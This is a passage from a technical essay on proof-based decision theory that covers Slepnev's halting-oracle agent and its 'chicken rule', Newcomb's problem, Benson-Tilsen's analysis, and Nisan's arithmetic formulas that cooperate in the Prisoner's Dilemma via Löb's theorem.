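    return the action with the largest u    # step 3: choose the best
```

In step 1, the agent asks the oracle one question per action. Step 2 also needs only one question per action, even though u could be any number. The agent asks whether a program that searches all the proofs of S for any statement of the form A()=a ⇒ U()=u would ever stop. If the answer is yes, the agent runs that program and reads off u. If the answer is no, Slepnev's instruction is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".

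The chicken rule is named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If S proves A()≠a, which amounts to predicting that the agent won't do a, the agent does a. Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) calls this the "diagonal step" and compares it to Turing's argument about halting. Turing's program makes a universal predictor impossible, whereas the chicken rule only prevents a sound S from proving A()≠a.

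In a comment under the 2011 post, Nesov traced the rule to a discussion of agents without oracles on a decision theory mailing list in April of that year. Nesov's version was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." A few days before the post, Slepnev brought up a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the rule gives a much neater result there. Slepnev confirmed this account.

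### Why the agent takes one box

In Newcomb's problem, action 1 is taking only the opaque box and action 2 is taking both boxes. Slepnev's proof that the agent one-boxes has two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves that A()=1 ⇒ U()=1000000 and that A()=2 ⇒ U()=1000. Both implications follow from the text of U, regardless of how A works.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S proved A()=1 ⇒ U()=42. Together with Lemma 1, this would give a proof of A()≠1, because U() cannot be both 42 and 1,000,000. In step 1, the agent would then take an action that S had proved it would not take. This would be action 1, unless the agent checks action 2 first and S disproves that as well. In either case S would have proved something false, contradicting its soundness. The same argument covers action 2.

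Step 1 therefore returns nothing. Step 2 finds $1,000,000 for action 1 and $1,000 for action 2, so step 3 picks action 1 and U returns $1,000,000.

One reader asked why anyone would need this agent, since a program that just returns 1 also gets the million. Slepnev answered that the same code for A works in many worlds. For example, if the clear box held $2 million, S would prove A()=2 ⇒ U()=2000000 and the agent would take both boxes, while the simpler program would still take only one.

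As long as S is sound, the chicken rule never fires. It matters because it prevents S from disproving any action, so S proves at most one utility for each action.

The agent is still deterministic, but in Slepnev's words the oracle keeps determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". PA can prove the output of any ordinary program that halts by listing the steps of its run. This agent's run, however, includes answers from the oracle. If the oracle answers yes, there is a finite proof that S can check, but if it answers no, S has no proof of some statement, and a consistent S never proves that about itself. In Newcomb's problem the run begins with two no answers, one for A()≠1 and one for A()≠2, so S cannot trace the run past step 1.

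### Why consistency is not enough

The post first said that an agent playing chicken would make S inconsistent. A reader called Misha pointed out that it would only make S unsound, and Slepnev corrected the text. The difference turns on the order of the checks in step 1. Suppose the agent checks action 1 first, and write □ for "S proves". If S disproves action 1, then S really is inconsistent:

1. S ⊢ A()≠1, by assumption.
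2. S ⊢ □(A()≠1), because S can verify its own proof.
3. S ⊢ A()=1, because the code takes action 1 as soon as this check succeeds.

The argument doesn't work for action 2. To conclude A()=2 from a proof of A()≠2, S would also have to prove that the earlier check on action 1 failed, meaning that S has no proof of A()≠1. S can prove this only if it is inconsistent, so a consistent S might prove A()≠2 even though A()=2.

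This can happen when S is PA plus □⊥, the system from the discussion of soundness, which is consistent but contains the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. S proves that S itself is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, including A()≠1. By the agent's code, S then proves A()=1, and hence A()≠2. When the agent runs, the check on action 1 fails, because S is consistent and proves A()=1. The check on action 2 succeeds, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If the agent checked the actions in the other order, it would one-box and get the million, but not because one-boxing pays more.

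Slepnev and a reader worked out in the comments how much one has to assume about S. With two actions, S must remain consistent when we add the axiom that S is consistent. PA plus □⊥ does not meet this condition. A sound system meets it and the stronger ones required for more actions, so it is convenient to assume that S is sound.

As with the 2010 agent, S itself cannot carry out the argument for one-boxing, because Lemma 2 would require S to prove its own consistency. S also doesn't prove A()=1. If it did, it would also prove A()≠2, and the agent would take both boxes.

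This led one commenter to suspect the whole proof. Anyone who follows it concludes that A()=1, and therefore that A()≠2, so the commenter asked whether the agent should find the same proof and play chicken. Other commenters replied that the proof isn't in S, because it assumes that S is sound, and the agent looks only at what S proves. If S is Peano arithmetic, the proof works in set theory, which proves that Peano arithmetic is sound. An agent that used set theory as its S would work just as well, but we would need a still stronger assumption to show it.

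### What S must know about the oracle

Another commenter suspected that the definition was circular. A halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, and we can define which of those halt without mentioning an oracle. But A and U call the oracle. If we defined an oracle as a device that reports which programs halt when they can call that same oracle, we would be using the oracle to define itself.

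Slepnev's agent avoids this by using its oracle only to check whether a search through the proofs of S will succeed, never whether A or U halts. The search program is an ordinary program with no oracle. It looks for statements that mention A and U, but it handles them only as text, so it can look for the string "A()≠1" at the end of a proof without running A.

S needs some axioms about the oracle, or it could prove very little about programs that call it, but these axioms can be weak. Slepnev thought it would be enough for S to have an axiom that the oracle is a pure function, meaning that it always returns the same answer to the same question. This guarantees that the predictor's call to A and the agent's own call give the same result, which is all Lemma 1 requires. S could also contain a full definition of the oracle, since "S proves P" is itself a statement of arithmetic. A() and U() then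 have definitions in arithmetic too, so the programs are no longer necessary.

A full definition doesn't let S predict all of the oracle's answers. One reader proposed an agent that returns b if S proves that it will return a, and otherwise returns a. The reader concluded that the oracle was impossible. Slepnev saw no contradiction. No oracle can answer every question about programs that call it, but this one answers enough of them for the agent to decide.

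### Optimal according to S

Every implication about a rejected action is true, so truth alone can't show that a decision was the best one. The oracle agent provides a stricter standard, under which an action is optimal according to S if S proves a utility for every action and no other action has a higher one. The chicken rule ensures that each action has only one provable utility, so the comparison has a definite result. If any actions are optimal according to S, the agent takes one of them.

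Nesov described the same fact in terms of theories. For every action a, we can add the axiom A()=a to S without producing a contradiction, because otherwise S would prove A()≠a. Each action, including those the agent rejects, therefore has a consistent theory of its consequences. Nesov at first thought this might settle an old problem about counterfactuals, but soon found it less interesting, because we could also get such theories by replacing A with an equivalent program that S cannot analyse. But we would first have to find every place where the world depends on A, and finding those places was the goal. With the chicken rule, the agent makes itself opaque to S, so nobody has to modify the world program.

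The agent identifies its copies through proofs, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) counts as a bonus of the approach. In the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both players run A, and U returns the first player's payoff. S proves that cooperating leads to 2 and defecting leads to 1, because the two calls to A return the same value, so the agent cooperates. It would also cooperate if the second player ran a rewritten version of A, provided that S proved the two versions equal.

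This standard of optimality is relative to S. If S has no proof of what some action leads to, the agent gives up, and Slepnev admitted that it's easy to write a world where this happens. The worlds where the agent reaches a decision are supposed to correspond roughly to "fair" problems, in which only the action affects the utility, but Slepnev had no strong argument that they do. A world that rewards agents for running a particular algorithm would be unfair, and for any decision theory, one can devise an unfair world that punishes it.

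A reader suggested keeping the agent from giving up by assigning zero utility to any action whose utility can't be proved. Slepnev agreed that such an agent would run but was reluctant to call it optimal. Proofs are often missing in games between players who are not alike, and Slepnev didn't want to suggest that the model had solved those games.

### Why not do something less strange?

Deliberately taking an action because S has ruled it out looks perverse, and several readers of the post proposed gentler rules.

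One suggestion was to drop step 1 and have step 3 skip every action that S disproves. The agent would then take the best of the remaining actions and never do anything absurd. But if S proves A()=1, it also disproves every other action, so the agent takes action 1 whether or not it is any good. A commenter replied that such an agent asks what it will do according to the laws of nature, when it should ask what to do.

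A second idea was to replace the calls to A in U with each action in turn, but this method misses copies of A that appear under another name. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against A′, a rewritten version of itself. After the replacement, A′ faces a player that always cooperates or one that always defects, and does best by defecting against either. The agent concludes that its choice has no influence on A′ and defects. A′ reasons the same way, so both players get 1 when they could have had 2. The reader who had proposed this method then added a step in which the agent tries to prove which players are equal to A. This handles the example but requires a list of the players in advance.

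A third suggestion was to assume a tiny chance that the agent acts at random, so that no action is impossible. This works in Newcomb's problem if the predictor's copy and the agent's body always make the same random choice, but it fails if their random choices are independent. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes. In the rare case where its body takes only one, the predictor's copy has most likely still taken both, so the opaque box is empty and one-boxing appears to pay nothing. Slepnev thought it unrealistic to expect separate copies to share their randomness, especially in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

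The chicken rule avoids these difficulties because it interferes with only one kind of proof. S can't prove A()=1, but it can still prove what follows if A()=1. Nesov suggested that control may consist of this combination, so that an agent controls an event when nobody can predict it outright but one can predict it given the agent's action.

Nesov also described a version for agents without an oracle. Unlike Slepnev's rule with the limit 10^L, it requires the programmer to know in advance that the natural implications have proofs of at most L symbols. The agent needs to search only for disproofs of up to slightly more than 2L symbols, which is long enough to combine two conflicting proofs. A commenter objected that L might depend on how long the agent searches, because the search is part of the agent and the proofs may be about the agent. Nesov agreed that this could happen. It doesn't happen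 in Newcomb's problem, where the natural proofs don't use the internal details of A.

### Is the chicken rule necessary?

Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied an agent without the rule, the same one that took the five in the 5-and-10 problem. For each action, the agent goes through a list of utilities in order and records the first one that PA proves follows from that action. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, or the higher-numbered action if there is a tie.

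In this model, the utility depends only on which action the agent takes, and PA proves the true result of each action. Let uᵢ be the true utility of action i, and let fᵢ be the first utility on its list. The agent always records one of these two numbers for action i. The search for action i stops at uᵢ at the latest, since PA proves the implication from action i to uᵢ. If it stops earlier, PA has proved that action i implies two different utilities. PA then proves A()≠i, so it proves the implication from action i to every utility on the list, including the first. The search must therefore have stopped at fᵢ.

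PA can carry out this argument too, and so it can reason about what the agent will record. Benson-Tilsen describes the outcome with three definitions, in which "greater" includes winning a tie:

- Action k is *above* action i if uₖ is greater than uᵢ. Otherwise, k is *below* i.
- Action k *dominates* action i if both uₖ and fₖ are greater than fᵢ.
- Action k is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

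Action k is above action i if k is truly better. Domination matters if PA disproves i, because the agent then records fᵢ for i and either uₖ or fₖ for k. If k dominates i, uₖ and fₖ are both greater than fᵢ, so the agent won't take i.

The theorem is that the agent takes the unique safe action. To prove it, let k be the action the agent takes. PA is sound, so it does not prove that the agent won't take k, and the agent has recorded the true utility uₖ.

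Suppose first that some action i below k dominates k. PA proves that if A()≠k is provable, the agent records fₖ for k and something greater for i, and therefore doesn't take k. So PA ⊢ □(A()≠k) → A()≠k, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ A()≠k. But the agent does take k, so PA would be unsound.

Now suppose k fails to dominate some action i above it. Since uᵢ is greater than uₖ, the agent can't have recorded uᵢ, or it would have preferred i to k. It must have recorded fᵢ, with fᵢ less than uₖ, and PA can prove this. As k doesn't dominate i, fₖ must be less than fᵢ. PA can then prove that if PA proves A()≠k, the agent records fₖ for k, which is less than fᵢ, and so doesn't take k. By Löb's theorem, PA again proves A()≠k, which is false.

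So the agent's action, k, is the only safe one. An action above k is unsafe because k dominates it, and an action below k is unsafe because it fails to dominate k.

In the 5-and-10 problem, the ten is above the five, so the agent takes the five exactly when the five dominates the ten. Both the true utility of the five, which is 5, and its first test must then be greater than the first test for the ten. Some choices of first test give these results:

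| First test for the five | First test for the ten | Does the five dominate the ten? | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Yes: 5 and 5 are both greater than 0 | the five |
| 10 | 10 | No: 5 is less than 10 | the ten |
| 0 | 3 | No: 0 is less than 3 | the ten |
| 0 | 0 | Only if the five has the higher number and so wins the tie | the five or the ten |

The first row is the failure derived earlier. In the third row, the agent finds a spurious implication, but it's harmless. PA proves that the agent won't take the five, so the agent records 0 for the five. It still records 10 for the ten and takes the ten. In the last row, renumbering the two actions costs the agent $5, although neither the world nor the lists have changed.

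A programmer who knew each action's utility could pick suitable first tests, but would then hardly need the agent. Benson-Tilsen's corollary concerns a programmer who knows only which actions and utilities are possible. Suppose there is no highest possible utility, and that action i has the lowest first test, fᵢ, which is an ordinary number. Some other action k may have a true utility greater than fᵢ. Its first test is also greater than fᵢ, because fᵢ is the lowest, so k dominates i. The agent will then never take i, even if i's true utility is a billion times k's.

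The only way to avoid this is to put ∞, a symbol that counts as greater than every number, at the top of every list. No action yields ∞, so PA proves A()=i ⇒ U()=∞ only if it also proves A()≠i. In that case the agent records ∞ for i, and it then takes an action for which it has recorded ∞. The first test on each list therefore acts as the chicken rule. If there is a highest possible utility, it can be used in place of ∞.

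MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced the paper, limits the conclusion to "this class of simple agents", but the central argument doesn't depend on lists. If PA can prove from an agent's code that the agent won't take action a whenever PA proves it won't, then PA ⊢ □(A()≠a) → A()≠a. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A()≠a, so the agent never takes a, whatever utility a would have yielded. An agent can therefore take a only if PA cannot prove that the agent would respect a disproof of a.

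### Doubts about the rule

Benson-Tilsen still found the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It ensures that it can't prove what it is about to do, even though it can see its own code. The corollary is some evidence that agents with unlimited powers of deduction have no better option. Benson-Tilsen took this as a reason to study agents that don't know everything their beliefs imply. Such an agent doesn't need to sabotage its self-knowledge if it hasn't yet worked out its own decision.

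The sabotage only stops the agent from proving outright which action it will take. The agent can still prove that a copy will take the same action, which is all it needs in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma.

Benson-Tilsen also leaves open whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. If S is sound, step 1 never returns anything, so it looks like dead code when the agent runs. The step is useful only because it rules out proofs that would exist without it, so an agent that judged each line by what it does when run might delete it. But the agent can't prove in S that the step never returns anything, because that would amount to proving that S is consistent.

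*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule can miss a contradiction that arises indirectly. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. A brain scan shows that it will picture 5. If it chose the ten, it would also have to picture 10, which contradicts the scan, so assuming that it chooses the ten lets us prove that it gets any utility at all. Yet nobody has proved directly that the agent won't choose the ten. A similar problem arises if we replace the mental picture with a perfect predictor's forecast.

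This objection doesn't work against the agent with an oracle. If S contains the facts about the scan and the link between picturing and choosing, then S also proves that the agent won't take the ten. The oracle reports that proof, however indirect, and the agent takes the ten, so S has proved something false. A sound S therefore can't contain all those facts. An agent with a limited search is more vulnerable to the objection because it might find the misleading implication before the proof that it won't take the ten.

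The post's more general complaint is that the rule is a "hack" that avoids one kind of contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals. This complaint holds even with an oracle, because the rule ensures that S proves at most one result for each action, but that result may be wrong. This happened in Eisenstat's world, where PA had not ruled out action 1 and still proved that it would yield nothing.

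## Can a formula of arithmetic make a decision?

The agent with a halting oracle already has a definition in arithmetic, so we can leave out the program and write the agent as a formula of PA.

Slepnev, in *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, gives a very small example. Somebody asks the agent "Would you like some chocolate?" and hands over chocolate if the answer is yes. Let A be a sentence that is true if the agent says yes, and U a sentence that is true if it gets chocolate:

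U ↔ A
A ↔ □(A → U)

The rule for A is to say yes if PA proves that saying yes leads to chocolate, and no otherwise. PA proves A → U directly from the offer, so □(A → U) is true. This makes A true, and therefore U.

If the offer is reversed, so that U ↔ ¬A, the agent gets chocolate only by saying "no". The implication A → U is then equivalent to ¬A, so A is true only if PA proves ¬A. But if PA proved ¬A, it could also prove that such a proof exists, and therefore prove A, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, A is false and the agent again gets its chocolate. Slepnev jokes that A seems to be trying to make U true.

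### Nisan's agent

Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, worked out a version with numerical payoffs and two players, and credited the ideas to Slepnev and Nesov. The world formula U defines a pair of payoffs, one for player 0 and one for player 1. The agent formula A takes two inputs: the Gödel number of U, and an index i for the player whose payoff counts. Its value is C or D, which stand for "cooperate" and "defect" in the Prisoner's Dilemma and are just labels elsewhere. The first line that applies gives the value:

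```
A(⌜U⌝, i) =
    D   if PA proves "A(⌜U⌝, i) = C"            # chicken
    C   if PA proves "A(⌜U⌝, i) = D"            # chicken
    C   if, for some numbers a > b, PA proves   # comparison
           "A(⌜U⌝, i) = C → player i gets a, and
            A(⌜U⌝, i) = D → player i gets b"
    D   otherwise                               # default
```

Slepnev's program gives up if it can't find a payoff for every action. Nisan's formula returns D in that case, so it has a value in every world.

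A can appear on both sides of its definition without circularity because on the right it appears only inside quotation marks, as part of a sentence that PA may or may not prove. We can write the four lines with a variable x in place of A, so that they refer to whatever formula has the number x. A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with inputs then gives us a formula A that PA proves equivalent to those lines with A's own number substituted for x. We have to define the world U the same way, because it mentions A(⌜U⌝, i), which contains U's own number.

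One commenter said the construction was wrong because the comparison line says "for some a and b" outside the quotation but uses a and b inside it. Nisan answered that the line is shorthand. Written in full, the line uses a function that takes the number of a formula with two blanks, fills the blanks with the numerals for a and b, and returns the number of the resulting sentence. PA can define that function, so it can also express "for some a > b, PA proves the sentence with a and b filled in". Nesov called the omission a minor technical inaccuracy.

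### When does the agent play chicken?

The proofs about A depend on a lemma with four parts. Here A is short for A(⌜U⌝, i), where U and i can be anything, and PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

1. If PA proves A=C, then PA is inconsistent.
2. If PA is inconsistent, then A=D.
3. If PA proves A=D, then PA+1 is inconsistent.
4. If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, then A=C.

**Part 1.** Suppose PA proves A=C. PA can verify that proof and apply the top line of the definition, so it also proves A=D, which gives A a second, different value.

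**Part 2.** An inconsistent PA proves everything, including A=C. The top line then gives D.

**Part 3.** Suppose PA proves A=D. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove A=C, by part 1, so the second chicken line applies and A=C. This argument can be formalized in PA, which also proves that PA proves A=D, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then A=C". PA+1 contains PA and has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves both A=D and A=C.

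**Part 4.** If PA+1 is inconsistent, then PA proves that PA is inconsistent. PA also proves part 2, so it proves A=D. If PA is nevertheless consistent, it doesn't prove A=C, and the second chicken line gives C.

So there are three cases:

| Case | Value of A |
|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | D |
| PA is consistent, PA+1 is inconsistent | C |
| PA+1 is consistent | C if the comparison succeeds, otherwise D |

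If PA is sound, only the bottom row describes reality, and the agent never plays chicken. Slepnev's two-action program needed the same assumption. But PA cannot rule out the other two rows, because it would then prove its own consistency, so any proof in PA about the value of A has to cover all three rows.

### A simple choice

Suppose player 0 gets p for C and q for D, and nothing else matters. Nisan shows that if PA+1 is consistent, A=C exactly when p is greater than q.

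If p is greater than q, PA reads both payoffs off the definition of U. The comparison succeeds and A=C.

Suppose p is not greater than q. PA still proves that C yields p and D yields q. If it also proved another payoff for C, it would prove A≠C and therefore A=D, which part 3 of the lemma excludes. If it proved another payoff for D, it would prove A=C, which part 1 excludes. PA can therefore prove only the payoffs p and q, so the comparison fails and A=D by default.

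This agent takes the ten in the 5-and-10 problem whether the ten is labelled C or D. It takes the ten because of a proof if the ten is C, and because PA has no proof that the five is better if the ten is D.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against itself

Nisan's players have these payoffs, with player 0's first:

| | Player 1: C | Player 1: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 0: C** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 0: D** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

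A₀ stands for A(⌜U⌝, 0) and A₁ for A(⌜U⌝, 1). In Slepnev's version of the game, both players were the same call A(), so their choices were trivially equal. Here the players share a formula but have different inputs. The value of A₀ depends on what PA proves about player 0's payoff, and the value of A₁ on what it proves about player 1's, so proving in PA that the two values are equal requires an argument.

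Nisan's original argument uses Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves A₀=A₁. Then only the outcomes on the diagonal of the table are left, so PA also proves that each player gets 1 after C and 0 after D, which is the proof the comparison line requires for both players. The players then agree in all three cases of the lemma. If PA is inconsistent, both do D. If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, both do C. If PA+1 is consistent, neither player plays chicken, the comparison succeeds and both do C.

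We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA ⊢ □(A₀=A₁) → A₀=A₁, and Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ A₀=A₁. The proof we supposed to exist therefore does exist. Both players cooperate and get 1 each, provided that PA+1 is consistent, which it is if PA is sound.

Slepnev thought that a properly defined agent shouldn't need Löb's theorem here, and suspected that Nisan had made A asymmetric by accident. Nisan later found a proof without the theorem that left the definition unchanged. It works backwards from an act of cooperation. Reason in PA, and suppose that PA+1 is consistent and A₀=C:

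1. Neither chicken line applied, so the comparison succeeded: for some a > b, PA proves that player 0 gets a after C and b after D.
2. By the payoff table, C can bring player 0 only 1 or −1, and D only 2 or 0. If a or b were any other number, PA would have disproved an action, which the lemma excludes.
3. The only possible pair with a > b is 1 and 0.
4. So PA proves that player 1 does C if player 0 does C, and D if player 0 does D. In other words, it proves A₀=A₁.
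5. PA then also proves that player 1 gets 1 after C and 0 after D, so A₁=C.

By the same argument, A₁=C implies A₀=C, so the players agree if PA+1 is consistent. They agree in the other two cases by the lemma. PA therefore proves A₀=A₁, and both players cooperate as before.

Step 2 needs further justification because the reasoning takes place inside PA, where a is a variable with no given value. To say that PA would have disproved an action, we need to know that whenever a differs from 1, PA proves that the numeral for a differs from 1. Nisan derives this from the converse Barcan formula, which states that if PA proves "φ(x) for every x", then for every x it proves φ of the numeral for x. The payoffs also have to be coded as natural numbers, the only numbers PA deals with directly. Nisan codes a fraction as three natural numbers, x, x′ and x″, standing for (x − x′)/(x″ + 1), so −1 becomes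 0, 1, 0.

### Swapping the labels

Suppose we exchange the effects of C and D, so that both players get 1 if both do D and 0 if both do C. A player who does C while the other does D gets 2, and the other gets −1. Only the names in the game have changed, but Nisan could not simply exchange the letters in the proof. The agent does C if PA proves that C is better, and D otherwise. So showing that D is better isn't enough to show that the agent does D. One also has to show that PA doesn't prove some spurious comparison in favour of C.

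A reader suggested adding a line that returns D if D is provably better. Nisan pointed out that the line for C would still come first, so one would have to show that that line doesn't apply. The post originally listed the result as a conjecture, which Nisan later proved using the same method as the proof that avoids Löb's theorem.

Suppose again that PA+1 is consistent and A₀=C. The payoff for C is now 0 or 2, and for D it is −1 or 1. Three pairs could have made the comparison succeed:

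- **C pays 0 and D pays −1.** Both payoffs require player 1 to do C, so PA has proved A₁=C. The lemma excludes this.
- **C pays 2 and D pays 1.** Both require player 1 to do D, so PA has proved A₁=D. The lemma excludes this too.
- **C pays 2 and D pays −1.** PA has proved that player 1 always does the opposite of player 0. It follows that player 1 also gets 2 after C and −1 after D, so player 1's comparison succeeds and A₁=C.

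So A₀=C implies A₁=C, and the reverse holds by symmetry. PA again proves A₀=A₁, and this time it follows that C yields 0 and D yields 1. If PA proved any other payoff for an action, it would also prove that the action isn't taken, so the comparison fails. Both players choose D and get 1.

### Definable but not computable

Nisan first described the function behind A as recursive, meaning that a program can compute it, but withdrew this during a discussion with a reader. No program that always halts can work out A from its definition, because either answer would be wrong. PA proves the output of every program that halts, so if the output were C, PA would prove A=C, and the definition would give D. If the output were D, PA would prove A=D but not A=C, since PA is consistent, and the definition would give C.

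A one-line program that prints "C" gives the right answer for the original Prisoner's Dilemma, although PA can't prove that it does. But no single program gives the right answer for every world. For any program T without inputs, there is a world where D pays 1, and C pays 2 if T halts and 0 if it doesn't. If T halts, PA proves that C pays 2, so A=C. If T never halts, A=D, because a successful comparison would make the agent do C and get 0, and PA would then have proved a false statement about the payoff of C or of D. A program that gave the right value of A for every world could therefore be used to decide whether any T halts, which no program can do.

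Logicians call a function representable in PA if PA proves the correct output for each input, and definable if some formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the right inputs and outputs. Nisan's final correction was that A is "only definable". PA has a formula for A and can prove theorems about it, such as A₀=A₁, but it can't prove that either player cooperates.

A program with a provability oracle can compute A by asking the oracle at most three questions, one for each chicken line and one for the comparison. In his slides, Slepnev therefore treats programs with provability oracles as equivalent to formulas of PA, and programs that search through proofs up to a fixed size as "almost" equivalent.

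### In what sense does a formula decide?

A formula doesn't run, and there is no moment at which it decides. Whether A₀=C holds is a fact of arithmetic. Nesov had addressed a similar worry about programs in *Controlling Constant Programs*. An agent usually can't infer whether a statement such as A()=1 is true, but its decision can make the statement true or false, and the truth of many other statements follows. Nesov named this "ambient control", because the agent affects the world wherever a fact about its decision has consequences, not only where its body is.

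In *Notion of preference in ambient control*, Nesov (2010) extended the account to things that aren't programs, sixteen months before Nisan's post. Nesov starts with a theory such as PA or set theory and adds two symbols, A for the actual action and O for the actual outcome, with axioms that define each. The definition of O doesn't have to be a program, and O could be a real number or an infinite set. The definition of A can also take any form, as long as it is correct. The agent then controls a fixed definition, in the sense that its action determines which object the definition refers to.

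On this account, it matters how the agent refers to its action. If the action is 2, then "2" and the agent's own code define the same action. But the agent has to reason from its code, because knowing its action as "2" would allow spurious counterfactuals about taking action 1.

Nisan's formula fits this scheme except in how the action is performed. Nesov's agent is partly outside its theory. It has a list of actions that it knows how to perform, finds a proof about one of them, and performs it. Nisan's formula has no separate agent to perform the action, so its definition fills that role. Saying that A "chooses" C means that A's definition makes its value depend on what PA proves about the results of C and D. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* describes a similar sentence as choosing to be true if it can prove that its truth leads to the desired outcome, and calls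 this description a metaphor.

A deterministic program's code fixes its output in advance, and we still say that a chess program chooses its moves, so a formula's fixed value doesn't by itself make its "decision" a mere metaphor. The more important difference between programs and formulas is that a program goes through a stage at which it hasn't yet worked out its own output, and it can compare its options during that stage. As Nesov's *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* notes, an agent without an oracle only needs to avoid predicting its decision until it has made it. A formula has no such stage, and its options stay open because PA never proves its value.

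In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives the combination that Nesov identified with control. PA doesn't prove that player 1 cooperates, but it does prove that player 1 cooperates if player 0 does. Wei Dai asked Nesov how an agent should know which parts of the world to make unpredictable. Nesov suggested that it might make as many facts unpredictable as possible, so long as they remain predictable given its action. Nisan's agent plays chicken only with proofs about its own value, but player 1 becomes unpredictable too. This is because PA proves A₀=A₁, so a proof of A₁=C would yield a proof of A₀=C.

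A reader, gRR, asked why the world shouldn't take the agent as an input, which would give the agent an ordinary control variable. U would receive the Gödel number of an agent and return the payoff that this agent earns. Nisan objected that U would have to evaluate any agent from its Gödel number. A universal machine can do this for programs that halt, but A isn't such a program. For arbitrary formulas the task is impossible, because by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. So U has to mention A directly, and the way the payoff depends on A has to be derived in PA.

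### Letting the formal system decide

Nesov's *Consequentialist formal systems* (2012) moves the decision into the system that produces the theorems. It suggests that the agent's preferences should guide what the system proves, and that the agent should just follow the theorems. Part of the motive was the danger of hostile proofs, such as the one Slepnev's program Q supplies.

For statements P and utilities u, Nesov adds this axiom to the system:

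[(□P → U=u) ∧ U≤u] → P

In words, if the provability of P would bring about the best possible utility, then P is true. An agent uses the system by picking a new symbol B with no other meaning. It takes action 1 if it finds a proof of B and action 2 if it finds a proof of ¬B. Suppose action 1 yields 10, action 2 yields 5 and U is never more than 10. Then □B implies U=10, so the axiom makes B a theorem, and the agent takes action 1. Several agents could follow the same theorems, and the system doesn't belong to any of them.

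Nesov hoped this would prevent spurious counterfactuals from arising in the usual way. The system derives consequences from the assumption that B is provable, and a proof that the agent takes action 2 doesn't refute that assumption in the way it refutes A=1.

The axioms turned out to be contradictory, as a commenter showed by substituting the falsehood ⊥ for P. In the example, the system proves U≤10, so the axiom reduces to (□⊥ → U=10) → ⊥. This is equivalent to "□⊥ and U≠10", so the system proves both its own inconsistency and that the best outcome doesn't happen. From □⊥ it can derive □P for every P, which reduces every other axiom to U=u → P. If the system can also show that U has one of finitely many values, it proves every statement.

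The commenter suggested replacing the axiom with a one-way rule of inference, so that nobody could use the implication in reverse, but wasn't confident that it would work. Nesov wanted to keep the standard rules if possible. Ties were also a problem. In a game of Dai's, two copies of an agent must pick different actions, and either way of doing so is optimal. The axioms would support both sets of instructions, which contradict each other.

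Nisan's construction adds no new assumptions to PA, so it avoids these problems. The definition of A only names something PA could already describe, and the choice depends on theorems PA already proves.

### What Nisan left open

Nisan ended the post with a list of questions. Some are about extensions to any finite number of actions, infinitely many actions, theories other than PA, real-valued payoffs, agents that reason under uncertainty, and computable agents. Another is how A fares in a Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric payoffs.

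AlexMennen suggested comparing a finite set of actions in pairs and choosing one that no other beats. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one, and the problem can turn into a contest to name the biggest number.

Real-valued payoffs are a problem because the comparison needs a numeral for each payoff, and most real numbers have no finite name. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes an agent that looks for lower bounds instead, searching for a limited time for proofs of A()=a ⇒ U()≥u and taking the action with the highest u. If S is sound, the agent gets at least that much. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search finds a proof that one-boxing yields at least $1,000,000, so the agent gets at least that amount, which it can do only by one-boxing. AlexMennen proposed a similar change to Nisan's comparison: do C if, for some number a, PA proves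 that C yields at least a and D at most a. This would also help when PA can rank two actions without proving their exact payoffs.

Nisan also asked what happens if the comparison line moves "for some a > b" inside the quotation, so that PA only has to prove that suitable numbers exist. The agent would then always do C, because PA can prove the new statement whatever the payoffs are. If A=C, let a be the actual payoff and b any smaller number; the claim about D is then true because its "if" part is false. If A=D, let b be the actual payoff and a any larger number; the claim about C is then true for the same reason. Nisan's original line avoids this by requiring a proof for two particular numbers.

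The lemma implies that PA can't prove outright what a player will do, even if that player's payoff doesn't depend on the other player's action. This can lower the other player's payoff. Suppose player 0 gets 1 for C and 0 for D, while player 1 gets 1 for matching player 0 and 0 otherwise. Player 0 does C, so player 1 should as well. But player 1 would choose C only if PA proved that player 1 gets 0 after D. PA can't prove this, because it can't rule out its own inconsistency, and if PA were inconsistent, both players would do D and player 1 would get 1. Player 1 therefore defaults to D and gets 0.

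The last two questions on the list are how to define "decision problem" well and whether any theorem shows that A is optimal in some sense.

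## What does provability logic add, and when is the agent provably optimal?

Nisan needed a separate proof for each game, and even swapping the labels C and D required a new one. In 2014, Slepnev and Fallenstein rewrote the agent in provability logic (GL), where a routine calculation shows what it does.

### From programs to modal formulas

A formula of GL contains letters that stand for sentences, the usual connectives, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (false), and □. It has no numbers, programs or Gödel codes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have studied GL since the early 1970s. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic.

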